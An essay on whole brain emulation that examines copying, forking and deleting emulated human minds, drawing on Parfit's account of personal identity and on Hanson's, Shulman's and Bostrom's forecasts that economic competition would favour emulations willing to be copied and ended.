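# Copying and Ending Digital Minds: Personal Identity and Whether People Could Come to Accept It

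## What it would mean to copy, fork and end a mind

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to run a human mind on a computer. Engineers would record the structure and activity of a person's brain, then use the record to build a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The model is called an emulation, or "em" for short in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of them. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being. Philosophers and economists discuss the idea anyway because, if a mind ran as software, someone could save it, start a second mind from the saved file, let the two go separate ways, and erase either.

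No human has yet had to decide how to feel about being copied or deleted. Hanson forecasts that competition would favour minds that take both calmly. Whether those minds would be right is a separate question, which leads into an old dispute about personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time.

### From a brain to a file

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the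 memory or report that it had none. A chatbot built from a dead relative's messages is therefore a simulation, which is not the subject here.

We can imagine several routes from brain to computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a destructive route, in which technicians freeze the brain, slice it and record its neurons and connections layer by layer. It also describes a gradual route, in which tiny devices learn the behaviour of neurons and replace them one by one until no biological neurons are left. A nondestructive scan would leave the living brain intact, but Chalmers saw no technology that would make one possible soon.

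All of this is far off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers had not yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Complete wiring maps exist for a tiny worm and for the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped finely enough to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A startup called Eon Systems claims to have emulated a fruit fly's whole brain and used it to drive a simulated body, but it had not released the new part of the work when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the claim. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined a later wave of virtual-fly videos and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The wiring map gives the number of contacts between two neurons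 but not their exact strength and delay, and most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and "a few decades" for a human one. Those estimates come from people who work on the problem, but nobody has a validated emulation of even a small animal to extrapolate from.

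### The one-hour copy

Suppose a worker already lives as an emulation, so the case doesn't depend on the difference between neurons and chips. At 9:00 her employer saves the state of her mind and starts a second mind from it. The second mind spends an hour checking a contract and hands in its notes. At 10:00 the employer deletes the second mind. The worker, who has been busy with something else since 9:00, carries on.

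The second mind is a copy. Because it is short-lived and exists for one task, it is what Hanson calls a "spur". The fork happens at 9:00, when one mind becomes two that have different experiences from then on. Each is a branch. The file saved at 9:00 is a backup, which someone could use to restart the worker as she was at that moment. All the copies that descend from her make up her lineage. Ending a branch means stopping it for good without keeping its latest state.

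Two descriptions of the deletion fit the events. In the first, it destroys very little. The worker and the backup still have everything the copy remembered from before 9:00, the contract notes are on file, and only an hour's thoughts and feelings are gone. In the second, the deletion destroys a whole person, who at 9:59 had a past, a half-finished thought and every ability needed to go on living.

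Changing the case shows which of the two someone relies on. Let the copy run for a day, a year or ten years before the deletion. After a day it has lost about as much as a person who cannot remember yesterday. After ten years it may have married, learned Portuguese and quarrelled with the worker over politics, and the backup would restore someone who knew nothing of all this. If the loss lies in the difference between the branches, then it starts near zero and grows, and the hard part is saying how fast. If the loss is a person, it is there in the first hour. ("Hour" has to mean an hour as the copy lives it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so on a machine running a thousand times faster than a brain, sixty minutes by the office clock would hold about six weeks.)

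In another version of the case, the original worker is lost when its machine fails at 9:30, so the copy is the only running branch. Deleting the copy at 10:00 leaves only the 9:00 file, and erasing that file too would end the lineage. Many people who were untroubled by the deletion in the first version will object to it in this one, although nothing about the copy itself has changed.

The last variant replaces the deletion with a pause. At 10:00 the employer stops the copy and saves its full state, so that someone could start it again next week or next century. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something close to this for today's most advanced AI systems. They suggest storing an instance's complete state when it terminates, so that it could be revived later, and spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the running budget on the storage. Where that costs too much, they would keep the starting file, every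 input and the random seeds, which are enough to recompute the final state exactly. Applied to the one-hour copy, this makes pausing harder to distinguish from ending. An employer who deletes the 10:00 state but keeps the 9:00 backup and a perfect log of the hour could run the hour again and arrive at the same mind. And if nobody ever restarts a paused copy, it gets no more life than a deleted one.

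### Exactly alike, and one and the same

Two new coins from one mint may be impossible to tell apart, but they are still two coins. Philosophers call this exact likeness qualitative identity, and use numerical identity to mean being one and the same thing. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. He would survive if someone killed the twin, but he would die if he were the one killed, and the twin's survival would be at best some consolation. The worker and her copy are likewise two minds, exactly alike at the instant of the fork and different a minute later. Bostrom and Shulman go further and hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, even if the runs are identical at every moment.

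The best-known test case is the teletransporter. A traveller steps into a booth, and a machine records the position of every molecule in her body, destroys the body, and builds an exact duplicate from new matter somewhere else. The duplicate walks out remembering the booth and goes on to do what the traveller had planned. What Chalmers calls the optimistic view holds that the traveller has made a journey, while the pessimistic view holds that she has died and someone just like her has taken over her life. People on both sides can agree about every molecule, so further measurement would not settle their disagreement.

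A teletransporter that didn't destroy the original would fork the person. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave and leave his body unharmed, so that both BioDave and DigiDave exist. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it does, because they hold that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, known as the closest-continuer theory, the worker's copy could become the worker at 9:30, when her machine fails. This implies that whether someone survives can depend on what happens to somebody else. Other philosophers tie identity to the living brain or organism, or to psychological continuity, the overlapping chains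 of memory, intention, belief and character that link a mind at one time to a mind at another. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but says that he would still hesitate before a destructive upload.

### Four questions

It is easy to slide from one of these questions to another without noticing:

- Is the later mind the same person as the earlier one?
- Is having such a successor as good as surviving?
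- Is it permissible to end a branch?
- Will people accept it?

The first distinction is between sameness and survival. If the worker's machine fails at 9:00 and her employer starts two copies from the backup, they cannot both be numerically the same as her, because then they would be the same as each other, and there are two of them. Yet it would be strange for her to dread having two successors as much as having none. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation other than identity, one that she could have to both copies. There can also be sameness without what matters in survival. If a disease wiped out every memory and trait but left the brain alive, someone who ties identity to the brain would say that the same person wakes up afterwards, but might find no comfort in that.

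Whether a mind survives through a successor does not settle what others may do to it. Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in its own survival, and that it need not be morally objectionable if consensual. Consent would not matter if survival were all that counted. An employer who moves a mind between machines against its protests may wrong it even while leaving it a good future. Conversely, a worker might regard the 10:00 deletion as a real death and still think it permissible because the copy agreed to it at 9:00 and again at 9:59, much as people allow a patient to refuse life-saving treatment.

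Acceptance is a matter of what people do and tolerate, so people can accept a practice that is wrong or reject one that is permissible. Bostrom and Shulman's warning example is factory farming, which continues at enormous scale although they see a strong case that it is wrong. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading ever happens, most people will become convinced that it is survival, and the dissenting belief will "seem faintly ridiculous". He argues independently that gradual uploading probably is survival. He remains uncertain about instant destructive uploading, and hearing from a thousand uploads who said they had survived would not obviously help him, since they would say so whether or not the process is survival.

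People can also accept something without believing that it is harmless. Acceptance here means willingness to be copied or ended, whatever the reason, so a count of willing people would not show why they were willing. One emulation might agree to deletion because she thinks her other branch is herself. Another might think that deletion is death but agree because her lineage needs the wages. A third might agree without ever having thought about it.

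### Welcoming copies and refusing to delete them

Being willing to be copied is different from being willing to be ended. A person may welcome copies of herself as one welcomes children, glad that they exist and proud of what they do, and regard deleting one as killing. Creating a copy gives her no more right to destroy it than a parent has to kill a child, and she may be more protective of it because it shares her memories.

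People could build an economy around that attitude. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky pictures temporary copies that finish a task and then "retire to a nice virtual life", running very slowly and therefore cheaply. He assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, and he thinks some of them would be comfortable making such copies because the copies could retire. His *Imagining yourself as a digital person* responds to the worry that this is still unfair to the copy, and sketches what it might be like to accept the role.

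Running one retired copy costs little, but the total grows as copies accumulate. Suppose that running costs are proportional to speed and that retired copies run at a thousandth of the working rate. A worker who makes eight short-lived copies a day, 250 days a year, adds 2,000 retired minds each year, and together they cost as much to run as two minds at full speed. After ten years, they cost as much as twenty. The growing cost would tempt people to delete retired copies, and they could easily drift into doing so without noticing. Karnofsky goes on to imagine people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem and then "keep only the most successful version", a phrase that leaves open whether the others are retired or deleted.

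Conversely, someone may hold that a mind has every right to choose its own deletion and still want strict limits on copying, because easily made copies could swamp an election or a welfare system. Bostrom and Shulman favour regulating digital reproduction partly for those reasons.

### If no one is there

The case of the one-hour copy is troubling only if the copy is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that copy. Its consciousness is a working assumption in what follows. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious.

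Chalmers uses gradual uploading to argue that an uploaded mind would be conscious. In his thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says she is conscious. Her consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade, or remain. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it fades, at some stage her experience is washed out or she has lost some of her senses, yet she sincerely believes that nothing has happened. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and infers that her consciousness remains to the end. The argument assumes that a circuit can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It also relies on the alternatives seeming implausible, which is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Chalmers grants that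 there is no "consciousness meter". Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject the conclusion.

If they are right that emulations are not conscious, the deletion at 10:00 ends no one's experience and is not a killing, though it may waste useful work. But anyone who had uploaded destructively in the hope of living on would be dead or, at best, in what Chalmers calls "a sort of zombified existence".

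If an emulation were unconscious, that might do little to change anyone's attitude towards it. It would still talk about its feelings, and would consent to deletion or beg to be spared in the words the original person would have used. Its colleagues could judge it only by those words and its behaviour. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious, though he admits it is logically possible that the process turns everyone into zombies.

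## The forecast that competition will select minds that accept copying and ending

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) was Robin Hanson's first account of how an economy of copied minds would change the attitudes of the people in it, written two decades before *The Age of Em*. Hanson granted that some people would doubt whether an upload, his word at the time for an emulation, feels anything. He could leave that question open because an upload would act just like the original brain. An employer who wants work done, or a lender who wants a loan repaid, does not have to know whether the upload is conscious.

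The main condition of Hanson's forecast, stated in his title, is that emulations arrive before anyone can write software that does what people do, since otherwise hardly anyone would pay for a copied worker. Hanson thought they might, because engineers can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program, provided they know the language it is written in.

### The lawyer who agrees to be copied

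Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who lives as an upload and doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep whatever the two can't share, including her job, her spouse and a painting, and the copy will start without them. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

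The copy needs no starting money, because as long as lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and take repayment out of its wages. The lawyer will therefore agree to another copy whenever the expected income is above her threshold. Each copy is another lawyer looking for clients, so pay falls. Suppose that contract lawyers earn 100 a year, that most would leave the trade if they earned less than 60, and that she would go on agreeing to copies until pay fell to 15. Pay then falls to about 15 and most of the other lawyers leave, but copies of her more than replace them, so the trade has more lawyers than before and most are her copies.

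Hanson grants that most uploads might reject this reasoning. Their refusal wouldn't protect them, because a few uploads who accept it would be enough to drive pay down, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep it high. Working in a trade that no upload has learned yet wouldn't help either, since a lender could finance copies who intend to learn it.

If people's values stayed as they are, Hanson thinks the expansion would stop early, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence. But copying changes who is in the population. Each time pay falls, the market adds copies only of the people still willing to work. Something similar happens among humans, but more slowly. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, and Hanson mentions the worry that small groups like this will eventually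 make up most of the population. Human generations are so long that the world changes faster than selection can keep up. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories turn out hardware, and a copy starts with all of the original's values, while a child takes on only some of a parent's. Investors would speed up the selection by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson expects that the values of the few uploads willing to work for the least pay will soon dominate.

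Nobody in this story has to change their mind. The average attitude shifts because some people have a million copies and others have none.

On Hanson's account, this kind of selection would favour whatever gives a lineage the best long-term return on its money, counting what it spends on new copies, new skills and leisure. Uploads who made copies simply because they liked having them would be numerous for a while and then lose out, as would uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves.

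### Eviction and the drunken party

In one paragraph of the 1994 article, Hanson says he expects evolution to favor people who can accept the death of a copy. He imagines a venture in which making a copy might be very profitable, but the copy will most likely fail, run out of money and be "evicted" from its brain and body. Many people would decline because they so dislike the prospect of such a death. Others would consider it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what they had experienced after the last copy was made.

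Suppose, to use invented figures, that each copy costs 10 to set up, nine ventures in ten fail, and the tenth returns 200. Ten attempts cost 100 and bring in 200, so a lineage that keeps accepting the offer doubles its money on average, with nine evictions for each success. A lineage that dreads eviction keeps its 100 and falls behind. Hanson adds in a footnote that selection should favour roughly risk-neutral values in the long run, and a horror of eviction works like extra risk aversion.

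The party comparison fits some evictions better than others. A copy that fails after one afternoon loses about as much as the drinker does, but Hanson's wording also covers a copy that struggles for five years before running out of money. An anonymous reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias pointed out another weakness, and suspected that the comparison obscures more than it explains. The brain that wakes up the next morning is still affected by what happened to it overnight, even if it has forgotten, but nothing that happens to a copy after the fork affects the mind that stays behind.

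### Short-lived copies in *The Age of Em*

The 1994 article treats ending as a risk that a copy faces, while *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes it as a routine part of work. Emulations in the book are comfortable making spurs, copies that start work in the morning and retire or end by the close of the day. Most emulations are spurs, and they do most of the work. Many of their tasks take one subjective hour. In a piece for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson wrote that spurs last "only a few hours".

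Hanson bases the one-hour figure on research on tiredness. In a passage quoted in a review on the blog Slate Star Codex, his book says that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute. After an hour's work, a person is about 6 percent below her best and needs six minutes to recover. Hanson infers that workers should take a break at least every hour or two and that employers will design many tasks to last about an hour. A spur can stop when a human worker would take a break, and Hanson concludes that "many spurs are likely to last for about this duration".

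Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, even though nobody learns anything from the tasks they do. The reviewer gives two examples of how this saves money. In the first, a company saves the state of a surgeon who has just slept well. It starts a copy from that state, lets it operate until it tires, then deletes it and starts another, so the surgeon needs to sleep only once. In the second, one emulation spends every day on holiday, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it to work for twenty-four hours. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9 percent of the company's emulations are at work at any given moment.

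Hanson also gave rough numbers for the "few" of 1994. Once engineers have scanned about a thousand people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of what it costs to run an emulation. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive lineages, which he calls clans.

The forecast depends heavily on what happens to the spur at the end of the day, because a mind that dreads deletion might happily accept retirement. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes a working life that may last only a few minutes, followed by a long retirement at a slower speed. Slowing down makes retirement cheap, since Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed over an enormous range. The Slate Star Codex review gives an example in which full speed costs $100 a year. A thousandth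 of that speed would then cost ten cents a year, which $10 in a bond paying 1 percent would cover indefinitely. The retiree would experience about one week every twenty years.

That retirement might be short. Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human being, and he guesses very roughly that the whole era would last a calendar year or two. A spur that slowed down a thousandfold would then live at human speed, and if its retirement lasted as long as the era, it would get a year or two of life in return for its hour of work. If it slowed down a millionfold, it would get between nine and eighteen hours. Hanson says the instability of the surrounding civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

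The speed at which retired copies run also determines how hard competition would push minds towards accepting deletion. After ten years, the worker who retires eight copies a day has 20,000 of them. If they run at a thousandth of working speed, she is paying for the equivalent of twenty extra minds, and a rival who deletes copies instead will easily undercut her. If they run at a millionth of working speed, they cost 2 percent as much as one working mind, and the rival gains almost nothing. So competition could strongly favour minds that are willing to make spurs while putting very little pressure on anyone to accept ending them.

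Hanson still expects emulations to be calm about the ending of a short-lived copy, or spur, which they would see not as death but as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, reports that a spur may last a couple of hours and then "end", and immediately explains that this means it dies. According to Slate Star Codex, the forecast hardly depends on who is right, because at least some emulations will think as Hanson describes, and they will be the ones who volunteer. Hanson is less sure about identity than his phrase suggests, since he says it isn't clear whether an emulation's identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart.

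He doesn't claim much certainty for the forecast as a whole either. The same reviewer quotes him as expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent allowing for the chance that they don't. One of those assumptions is that artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive.

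### What an employer gains by deleting

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already argued in more detail that willingness to be deleted would be a competitive advantage. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the paper. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims, and he argues that such groups would outproduce emulations that care mainly about themselves.

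Hanson's spurs start the day fresh, while Shulman's start from the worker's most productive recorded moment. A person's output varies a great deal with tiredness, boredom and distraction, and stops during sleep. An employer could save a worker's state at regular intervals, find the best one, and start a copy from it whenever a short task came in. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it, freeing the computer for another copy from the same state. If a job needed preparation, the employer could take a new snapshot after the worker had done it. For example, she might spend the morning reading a long contract, and copies from a noon snapshot could each check one clause. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of copies. Members of a superorganism would go along with this,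 while minds that cared about their own survival would rather escape.

Working from the peak raises output only once, but Shulman expects more from training, where gains can build on one another. A trainer could give a thousand or a million copies of the same person different lessons, test them all, use the best performers as the basis for the next generation's template, and delete the rest. If each generation were only 2 percent better than the one before, fifty generations would multiply productivity by about 2.7. The trainer could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, and he thinks the experiments are feasible only if the failures can be deleted. Some discoveries would work only for the person they came from, so a lineage that experimented on itself could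 steadily increase its lead.

Deletion would also keep a workforce loyal. Copies start with the motives of the saved original, but their values may change as they have different experiences. The employer could put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations, inspect the software directly, and then use only a state that had passed. If every copy agreed to end after a limited time, none would live long enough to change its mind. Retirement would work as well, if the retired copy could not act on its new opinions. Shulman thinks that groups with such dependable motives could cooperate without laws to enforce cooperation. For example, a lineage might have paid for expensive research on itself. If its members copied themselves freely, wages would collapse and the lineage would never recover the cost, but members who shared stable values could limit their copying.

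In Shulman's fully competitive market, wages fall until they just cover the rent on a computer. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid another for hardware, and minds that refuse deletion can't afford to run. A country could forbid this, but if economies double within weeks, a country that allowed it might soon have most of the world's wealth and weapons. Shulman expects the others would then either give up their rules or lose the power to keep them. He also considers a war that kills 90 percent of the victor's own population. People who feared death would see this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware, and would think of them much as it thought of an ordinary day's deletions. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a worldwide government could control the competition.

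### Willing for different reasons

Shulman thinks his argument holds regardless of why an emulation is willing to be deleted. Many combinations of belief and value would produce the same behaviour, and he thinks some people already have them.

One source of this acceptance is a view of personal identity. Someone who agrees with Derek Parfit that psychological connection is what matters in survival might see being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. Applying Parfit's view here takes an extra step, because it most directly concerns a person's successors, and the mind that outlives a deleted copy is more like a sibling, since both descend from the same saved state. Shulman distinguishes "copy-descendants" from "copy-siblings", and an emulation could easily care about one and not the other.

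The other sources of willingness that Shulman describes don't depend on any view of identity. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, even if she believed each death was real, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about the total good might agree to be replaced by an emulation that would do more of it. Trainers could also strengthen any of these motives through the same trial and selection they use to teach skills. Shulman points out that even a rather selfish emulation would want this, because if A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A will do best if B and C care equally about each other. He expects the most successful candidates for copying to have some mixture of productivity, values and views about identity.

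Of these routes to willingness, only the one through Parfit involves a belief about identity, so Hanson's economic argument doesn't establish his prediction that emulations won't see an ending as death. The market he describes rewards a lineage for betting on a copy that will probably fail, and the reward is the same if the lineage regards each failure as a death. The anonymous reader who criticised the party comparison on Overcoming Bias also asked whether selection might favour a willingness to die, as it has in honeybees and ants. Neither Hanson's nor Shulman's argument rules this out.

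In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that the people readiest to be copied would include egoists who don't identify with their copies at all. Such a person would agree to almost any terms, because someone else would have to live with them. But the employer would have trouble when it was time to delete the copy, which would be an egoist too. It would remember agreeing that the copy didn't matter, and would now find that it was the copy. Employers would soon learn to prefer minds that are willing both before the copying and at the moment of deletion. Unlike mere indifference to one's copies, belief in survival through other branches or a soldier's loyalty could make a mind willing at both points.

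### The same forecast as a warning

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes much the same workforce under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". Starting a digital worker would take no longer than loading a program, so a business could add copies when demand rises and end them when it falls. It could also replace a tired emulation every evening with a rested one from storage. This wouldn't suit someone writing a book, who would forget each day's work, but a trained shop assistant may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. A few workers would live continuously for years, with coaches and evaluators, and the best of them would serve as templates for millions of copies a day. Employers would delete the old copies when a better template arrived. In sensitive jobs, they might reset everyone regularly so that nobody had time to plan a revolt.

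Bostrom then imagines the start of one copy's day. The copy remembers finishing top of his class after years of training, then a holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and stirring music. He is eager to start work and "not overly troubled by thoughts of his imminent death". Emulations with what Bostrom calls death neuroses would have been less productive, so nobody would have chosen to copy them.

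This worker resembles the ones Hanson describes, but Bostrom uses the word "death" and takes little comfort from the worker's good mood. He argues that if investors copy whoever complies most readily, it makes little difference whether the workers are legally slaves or free employees. Investors might even select workers who volunteer to hand back any spare wages. One participant in the reading group called this fanciful, since workers on subsistence pay would have almost nothing to hand back. The participant thought the important question was whether people would make copies that they knew would be poor, and that if many already would, employers would need very little selection to find them.

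Calm workers would not necessarily be happy. Bostrom expects owners to be able to adjust an emulation's mood directly and to choose whichever mood produces the most work. If that is joyful eagerness, life could be close to paradise, with beautiful virtual surroundings and no illness. But life could be dreadful if anxious concentration works best, and he imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break is in forty-nine years, when he will die. Bostrom says nobody knows which it would be. Hanson is more optimistic. He says that productive people tend to be happier, and that being an emulation would seem good to most emulations.

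Shulman shares some of Bostrom's alarm. He fears that competing lineages would have to adopt risky changes to their own minds, and that this could end in a population that earlier generations would have thought worthless. But he thinks the trait that worries him could also help, because minds with stable, shared values could police agreements to limit the competition. Copies from rival lineages could serve on joint inspection teams and regularly return to their saved states. This ability to police agreements could support either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, so he wants the first emulations to be benevolent.

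### How quickly the willing could take over

The speed of such a takeover depends on how much faster willing lineages grow. Suppose, using illustrative figures that don't come from Hanson or Shulman, that willing lineages start at 1 percent of the population and grow 30 percent faster than the rest in every round of copying. The ratio of willing to unwilling minds starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.3 each round, so the willing make up half the population after about 18 rounds. If they grow only 5 percent faster, it takes about 94 rounds.

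| Growth advantage per round | Rounds to reach half, starting from 1 percent | Rounds to reach half, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 18 | 53 |
| 5 percent | 94 | 283 |
| 1 percent | 462 | 1,388 |

How quickly willing minds take over depends far more on the size of their advantage than on their starting share. Hanson thinks spurs can halve costs. If that saving turned entirely into faster growth, willing minds would go from 1 percent to half of the population in seven rounds. Making them ten thousand times rarer at the start would only triple the wait, which is why Hanson can build a forecast on a handful of unusual people. But that saving comes from making spurs rather than not making them. Where spurs can be retired at very slow speeds, deleting them instead could give an advantage of 1 percent or less, and willing minds would need hundreds of rounds to reach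 half.

Whether there would be time for that depends on how long each round lasts. If a round takes a month, 18 rounds would take a year and a half, but 94 would take nearly eight years, much longer than the year or two that Hanson guesses the whole era would last. Employers could shorten the rounds by replacing workers on computers they already own instead of waiting for new computers.

The calculation also assumes that copies keep the attitude they start with. If 5 percent of willing copies instead turn against being ended in each round, an advantage of 5 percent is slightly too small to make up the loss, and willing minds decline from their original 1 percent of the population. With an advantage of 30 percent, they still spread but level off at about 78 percent. Shulman's practice of starting every copy from the same tested state would keep such changes rare.

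Finally, the growth rates are based on the assumption that minds that refuse deletion lose their place in the economy. A law that guaranteed computing time to everyone who refused would shrink the advantage of the willing, and if it shrank to zero, the willing would stay at 1 percent indefinitely. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide regulation of copying could prevent the outcome he forecasts, but thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

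## The case that a copy's ending need not be a death

Competition could fill an economy with emulations who are calm about deletion even if all of them are wrong about what it does to them. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known argument that such calm could be justified. Parfit wrote about surgery and teleportation rather than emulations, but much of the later writing on copied minds starts from his cases.

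### One person becomes two

Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured, so surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. Two people wake up. Each believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has Parfit's character. The case assumes that either half of the brain can do everything the whole did. Parfit concedes that surgeons may never manage the operation, because dividing the lower brain would probably damage it. But the strangest part of the case, one consciousness splitting into two streams, has already happened to patients whose surgeons disconnected the two hemispheres.

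His argument goes like this:

1. A person would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into a healthy body like her own.
2. She would also survive if they moved one half and destroyed the other, since people have survived strokes that put half the brain out of action.
3. If the surgeons move both halves successfully, she has the same relation to each of the two people who wake up as she would have had to the single person in step 2.
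4. She can't be identical with both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
5. A second success can't turn survival into something as bad as death.
6. So identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is the relation she has to each of the two people.

Someone could resist step 4 by saying that she survives as both. Perhaps the two are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. But they might live on opposite sides of the world, age differently, and play tennis years later without recognising each other. We would then have to say that one person was playing against herself without knowing it. Or perhaps the two together make up a third person. Parfit asks how many people would be left alive, one or two, if the two fought a duel and one of them died.

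Parfit concludes that she is best described as neither of them, but he doesn't think this description reports a hidden fact. Once we know what all the members of the French Socialist Party did after it split in 1881, we have nothing more to discover about whether the old party ended or became one of the new ones. Parfit thinks people are like parties in this respect, because a person's continued existence consists of facts about a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events. He calls this the Reductionist View. If each of us were instead a soul, there would be a real fact about where the soul went, and he grants that identity could then plausibly be what matters.

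For step 5, Parfit compares a person who dreads division to someone who hears about a drug that doubles the years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference is that with division the extra years run at the same time. In *Personal identity and division*, a philosophy course handout, Speaks (2018) makes the same point with numbers. In the example, each half-brain transplant has a 60 percent chance of success. A patient who cares only about identity should ask the surgeons to try just one half, because if they try both, she survives only if exactly one operation works, which has a 48 percent chance. But trying both gives an 84 percent chance that at least one person will wake up with her memories and plans, and it seems obvious that she should choose it.

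A critic might object that identity adds uniqueness to the relation in step 6, and that uniqueness is worth having. Parfit accepts that identity includes uniqueness but thinks uniqueness can't be worth much. Suppose a teleporter sends a traveller's data to Mars, where a machine builds a replica. If uniqueness is part of identity, the replica is the traveller only until technicians near Jupiter build another from the same data. The traveller then ceases to exist, although nobody on Mars notices any change. Parfit allows that having a double could make life slightly worse. Both people might want to write the same book, and the woman they both love couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, which would satisfy two ambitions that don't fit into one life.

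### What relation R consists of

Parfit calls the relation that matters relation R. It is made up of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, as when someone remembers an experience, carries out an intention, or keeps a belief or a character trait. Parfit calls having such links psychological connectedness, and it comes in degrees. A woman of sixty has thousands of links to herself yesterday and far fewer to herself at forty. Connectedness is strong if a person has at least half as many links from one day to the next as nearly every actual person has.

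Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman may remember nothing of a certain day when she was twenty, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back to that day. Continuity can therefore link two minds that have very little in common. Parfit's Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both, and he considers connectedness more important.

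Parfit also argues that any cause of relation R will do. Suppose artificial eyes gave a blind woman the same visual experiences as natural eyes, and the same true beliefs about what was in front of her. We might refuse to call this seeing, but it would be just as good. Parfit thinks we value the brain as we value eyes, for what it does, so it shouldn't matter if an exact duplicate takes over. On this view, a person whom a teleporter destroys and rebuilds has a prospect "about as good as ordinary survival". Karpus and Strasser (2025) point out in *Persons and their Digital Replicas* that he dropped the word "about" in later work. His replicas have ordinary human brains, so applying his view to emulations also requires assuming that emulations are conscious.

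### Successors and siblings

None of this yet shows that the one-hour copy's ending is not a death. The traveller who uses the teleporter has a successor who remembers pressing the button and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The copy leaves behind only the worker and any mind restarted from the 9:00 backup, and they remember nothing of its hour. At 8:59 the worker can apply Parfit's argument about division directly, because both branches lie ahead of her. But by 9:59 the copy is near the end of one branch, and nobody will continue from where it stops.

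Parfit describes a community, first imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which both relations occur. Once a year, everyone over thirty enters a machine that destroys their body and builds a replacement that hasn't aged and remembers everything. Parfit adds that everyone also has a blueprint made each day in case of a fatal accident. The yearly replacement is a successor. Someone who dies in an accident gets only a sibling, built from the last blueprint, who knows nothing of the hours since. Parfit calls the members of this community potentially immortal, so he evidently counts having either one as a way of living on.

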